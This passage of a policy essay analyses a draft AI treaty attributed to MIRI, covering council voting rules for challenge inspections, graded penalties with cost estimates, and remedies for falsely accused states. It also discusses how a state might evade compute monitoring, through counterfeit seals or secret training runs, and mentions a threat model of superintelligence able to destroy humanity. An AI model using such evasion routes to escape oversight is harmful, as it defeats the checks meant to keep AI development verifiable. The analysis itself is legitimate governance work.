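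An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the council then found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI facilities. A state could take such actions on its own if it had credible evidence that somebody was developing superintelligence, meaning AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. It would normally have to try sanctions and similar measures first, limit harm to civilians, say publicly what would make it stop, and stop when the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

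The obvious weakness is that each of the two council members can veto an inspection of itself. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", but it could hardly be neutral when one of its two members is the accused. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries continue their own intelligence work and receive everything the technical body learns, though intelligence gathered from outside a sealed pod is a poor substitute for inspecting the inside.

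The veto would also protect a state that struck too readily, because the council reviews each Protective Action by consensus and the attacker could block a finding that its strike was unnecessary. The promise not to retaliate seems optimistic for two nuclear powers. The legal basis is also contested, because the article of the United Nations Charter that the draft cites refers to self-defense after an armed attack. Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty provides, and that written limits make misuse less likely. They chose short deadlines, hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before acting.

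Even in five days, the example site could exceed the draft's training limit more than 40 times if the monitoring had failed. The draft guards against this by having inspectors from both countries present to approve each monitored run, so the slow procedure matters mainly for sites or chips the inspectors don't know about.

A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to remove its large groups of AI chips or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues found little precedent for this, and a government that leaves because it feels threatened is unlikely to give up its computers. They also concede that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist yet. MIRI proposes starting with joint commitments and information exchange, then testing verification jointly before any binding limits.

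### One dispute under different voting rules

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same articles but a very different council. The council's 15 members are the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members, and eight votes are enough to approve a challenge inspection.

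Suppose a power fault has stopped the cameras and electronic seals on 11 pods for six hours. At pod 88's next monthly opening, 30 days later, inspectors find that the rival's passive seal is a counterfeit. The host agrees to a full examination of pod 88. It refuses to allow a full examination of the other ten pods, which it says run a military project, because the rival's seals on them match their records. The rival answers that anyone who could make one counterfeit could have made ten better ones. The host suggests that the rival planted the fake to see the project.

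The refusal matters because in 30 days pod 88 could have supplied at most 15% of the chip-hours needed for 10^25 operations, while all 11 pods together could have supplied 163%.

Engineers can't settle this dispute on the first day, because they agree about the seals but disagree about what follows. The standing commission can't settle it either, because its two members must reach consensus and the host's no vote now blocks the request. The two governments may still make a deal like the one at Votkinsk, perhaps letting a single inspector into three randomly chosen pods with the screens covered. But the host decides whether to offer such a deal, and the rival's alternatives are sanctions, sabotage or leaving the agreement.

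Under the 15-member rule, the result depends on states outside the dispute. Suppose the host and the rival each have four reliable allies on the council and the other five members are uncommitted. The rival starts with five votes and needs three more. Each uncommitted member might have a 60% chance of voting yes if the evidence is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak. Assuming they decide independently, the chances that the examination goes ahead are as follows.

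| Rule | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The host and the rival must both agree | 0% | 0% |
| 10 of the 15 members must approve | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 8 of the 15 members must approve | 68% | 6% |
| It goes ahead unless 10 of the other 13 object | 100% | 100% |

Only the simple-majority rule makes the outcome depend much on the quality of the evidence. The last rule resembles the one for chemical weapons, and the host can't win under it because its four allies and all five uncommitted members add up to only nine votes. The percentages probably overstate how well majority voting works. Governments often vote with whoever sells them chips or protects them, and if the five uncommitted members voted together, a single threat could decide the case.

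Examinations and penalties should probably have different voting rules. An examination does the host little lasting harm, so it should go ahead unless ten of the other 13 members object. A penalty does more damage and should need the votes of nine of the 13. The rival's four allies would then have to win over all five uncommitted members, which happens 59% of the time if each is 90% likely to agree. Neither great power will readily accept even these rules, but each would give up less than it seems to, because a host can still refuse to comply and face the consequences. A first agreement between only two states would have no other members to vote, so an examination could instead go ahead unless both states agree to stop it. The World Trade Organization adopts its panels' reports in a similar way.

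### Graded consequences

The council should choose penalties from a list the members agreed on beforehand, or it will argue about the penalty as well as the offense. The costs below use the earlier estimates of $3 per chip-hour and $41,000 a day for an idle pod.

| Consequence | When it applies | Cost to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many random examinations for a year | Nobody can explain a gap | About $5 million |
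| No training on 11 pods for 30 days | The panel finds that somebody altered the hardware | Up to $14 million |
| Power-down of the whole site for 30 days | The host defies the council or has run a forbidden training run | $218 million |
| Loss of benefits, such as imports of new chips | The host violates the agreement deliberately and won't correct it | Depends on the benefits |

The extra examinations are the easiest penalty for a host to accept, because they don't imply guilt, but they deter very little. Renting the computing for 10^25 operations would cost about $8.3 million, a rough minimum for what a secret run is worth to the host. With a 90% chance of detection and punishment, the penalty has to exceed $9.3 million to deter a run worth that minimum. The extra examinations are a smaller penalty than that, and the suspension is a larger one only if the pods would otherwise stand idle.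 A government that expects a military advantage will value the run at far more than its rental cost.

Suspending only some workloads leaves the machines useful. The companion draft would let inspectors restrict the connections between chips so that a cluster can answer users' requests but cannot easily train a model. The parties would have to test the restrictions first, because a host might find a slower training method that works over the restricted links.

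A power-down is much simpler to check, because a meter outside the building shows whether the chips are drawing electricity. Both MIRI drafts also require chips to be off whenever inspectors can't verify what they are doing, without assigning blame. A one-month power-down, costing $218 million, could deter a host that values a secret run at up to $196 million, again assuming a 90% chance of punishment. But it would also cut off customers who had nothing to do with the violation, and a rival could try to win the vote during a crisis in order to cut them off. The host should switch the site off itself, in stages, so that essential services can move elsewhere.

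Withholding benefits takes longer to work, though at Krasnoyarsk it achieved more than argument had in six years. The violator must want something that only the other members can supply. New chips are a good candidate for most countries, but would be less persuasive for a host that makes its own.

Each penalty also needs an agreed end, because a host that expects the penalty to continue whatever it does has no reason to cooperate. Inspections could return to their ordinary rate after a year without another unexplained gap, and the host could regain its training rights once inspectors had rebuilt and resealed the affected pods.

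### Remedies for a host wrongly accused

If the panel clears the host in the dispute over the 11 pods, the host will already have lost up to 22 days of work on each pod, worth about $10 million in all. Someone should compensate the host for this loss. Hosts that expect no compensation will resist even reasonable complaints, and a rival that risks nothing by complaining may do so too often.

An accuser that turns out to be wrong shouldn't always have to pay. The counterfeit seal was a good reason for suspicion, whoever made it. A fund that all members pay into could cover the loss when the accuser had reasonable grounds, and the accuser would pay if the panel found that it had invented or concealed evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a weaker rule, which has its council consider whether a state that abuses its right to a challenge inspection should bear some of the cost. If the panel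 can't tell who made the counterfeit, the parties would split the cost, as they do for an unexplained broken seal.

The rival could pay a deposit when it disconnects pods based only on its own claim. A deposit of $10 million would hardly discourage a great power that feared a secret model, but it might keep a small country from complaining even when it had good evidence. Smaller members could therefore ask the secretariat to bring complaints for them.

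Money won't repair all the harm from a false accusation. The body that announced the accusation should publish the clearance just as prominently, within a day of the panel's report. With the host's staff watching, the secretariat should return or destroy any images and data that inspectors collected only for the case. If rerunning the pods' calculations showed that the work was legitimate, the custodians should also subtract those chip-hours from the host's running total of unverified computing. Otherwise the false accusation would leave the host closer to its limit and make the next accusation more damaging.
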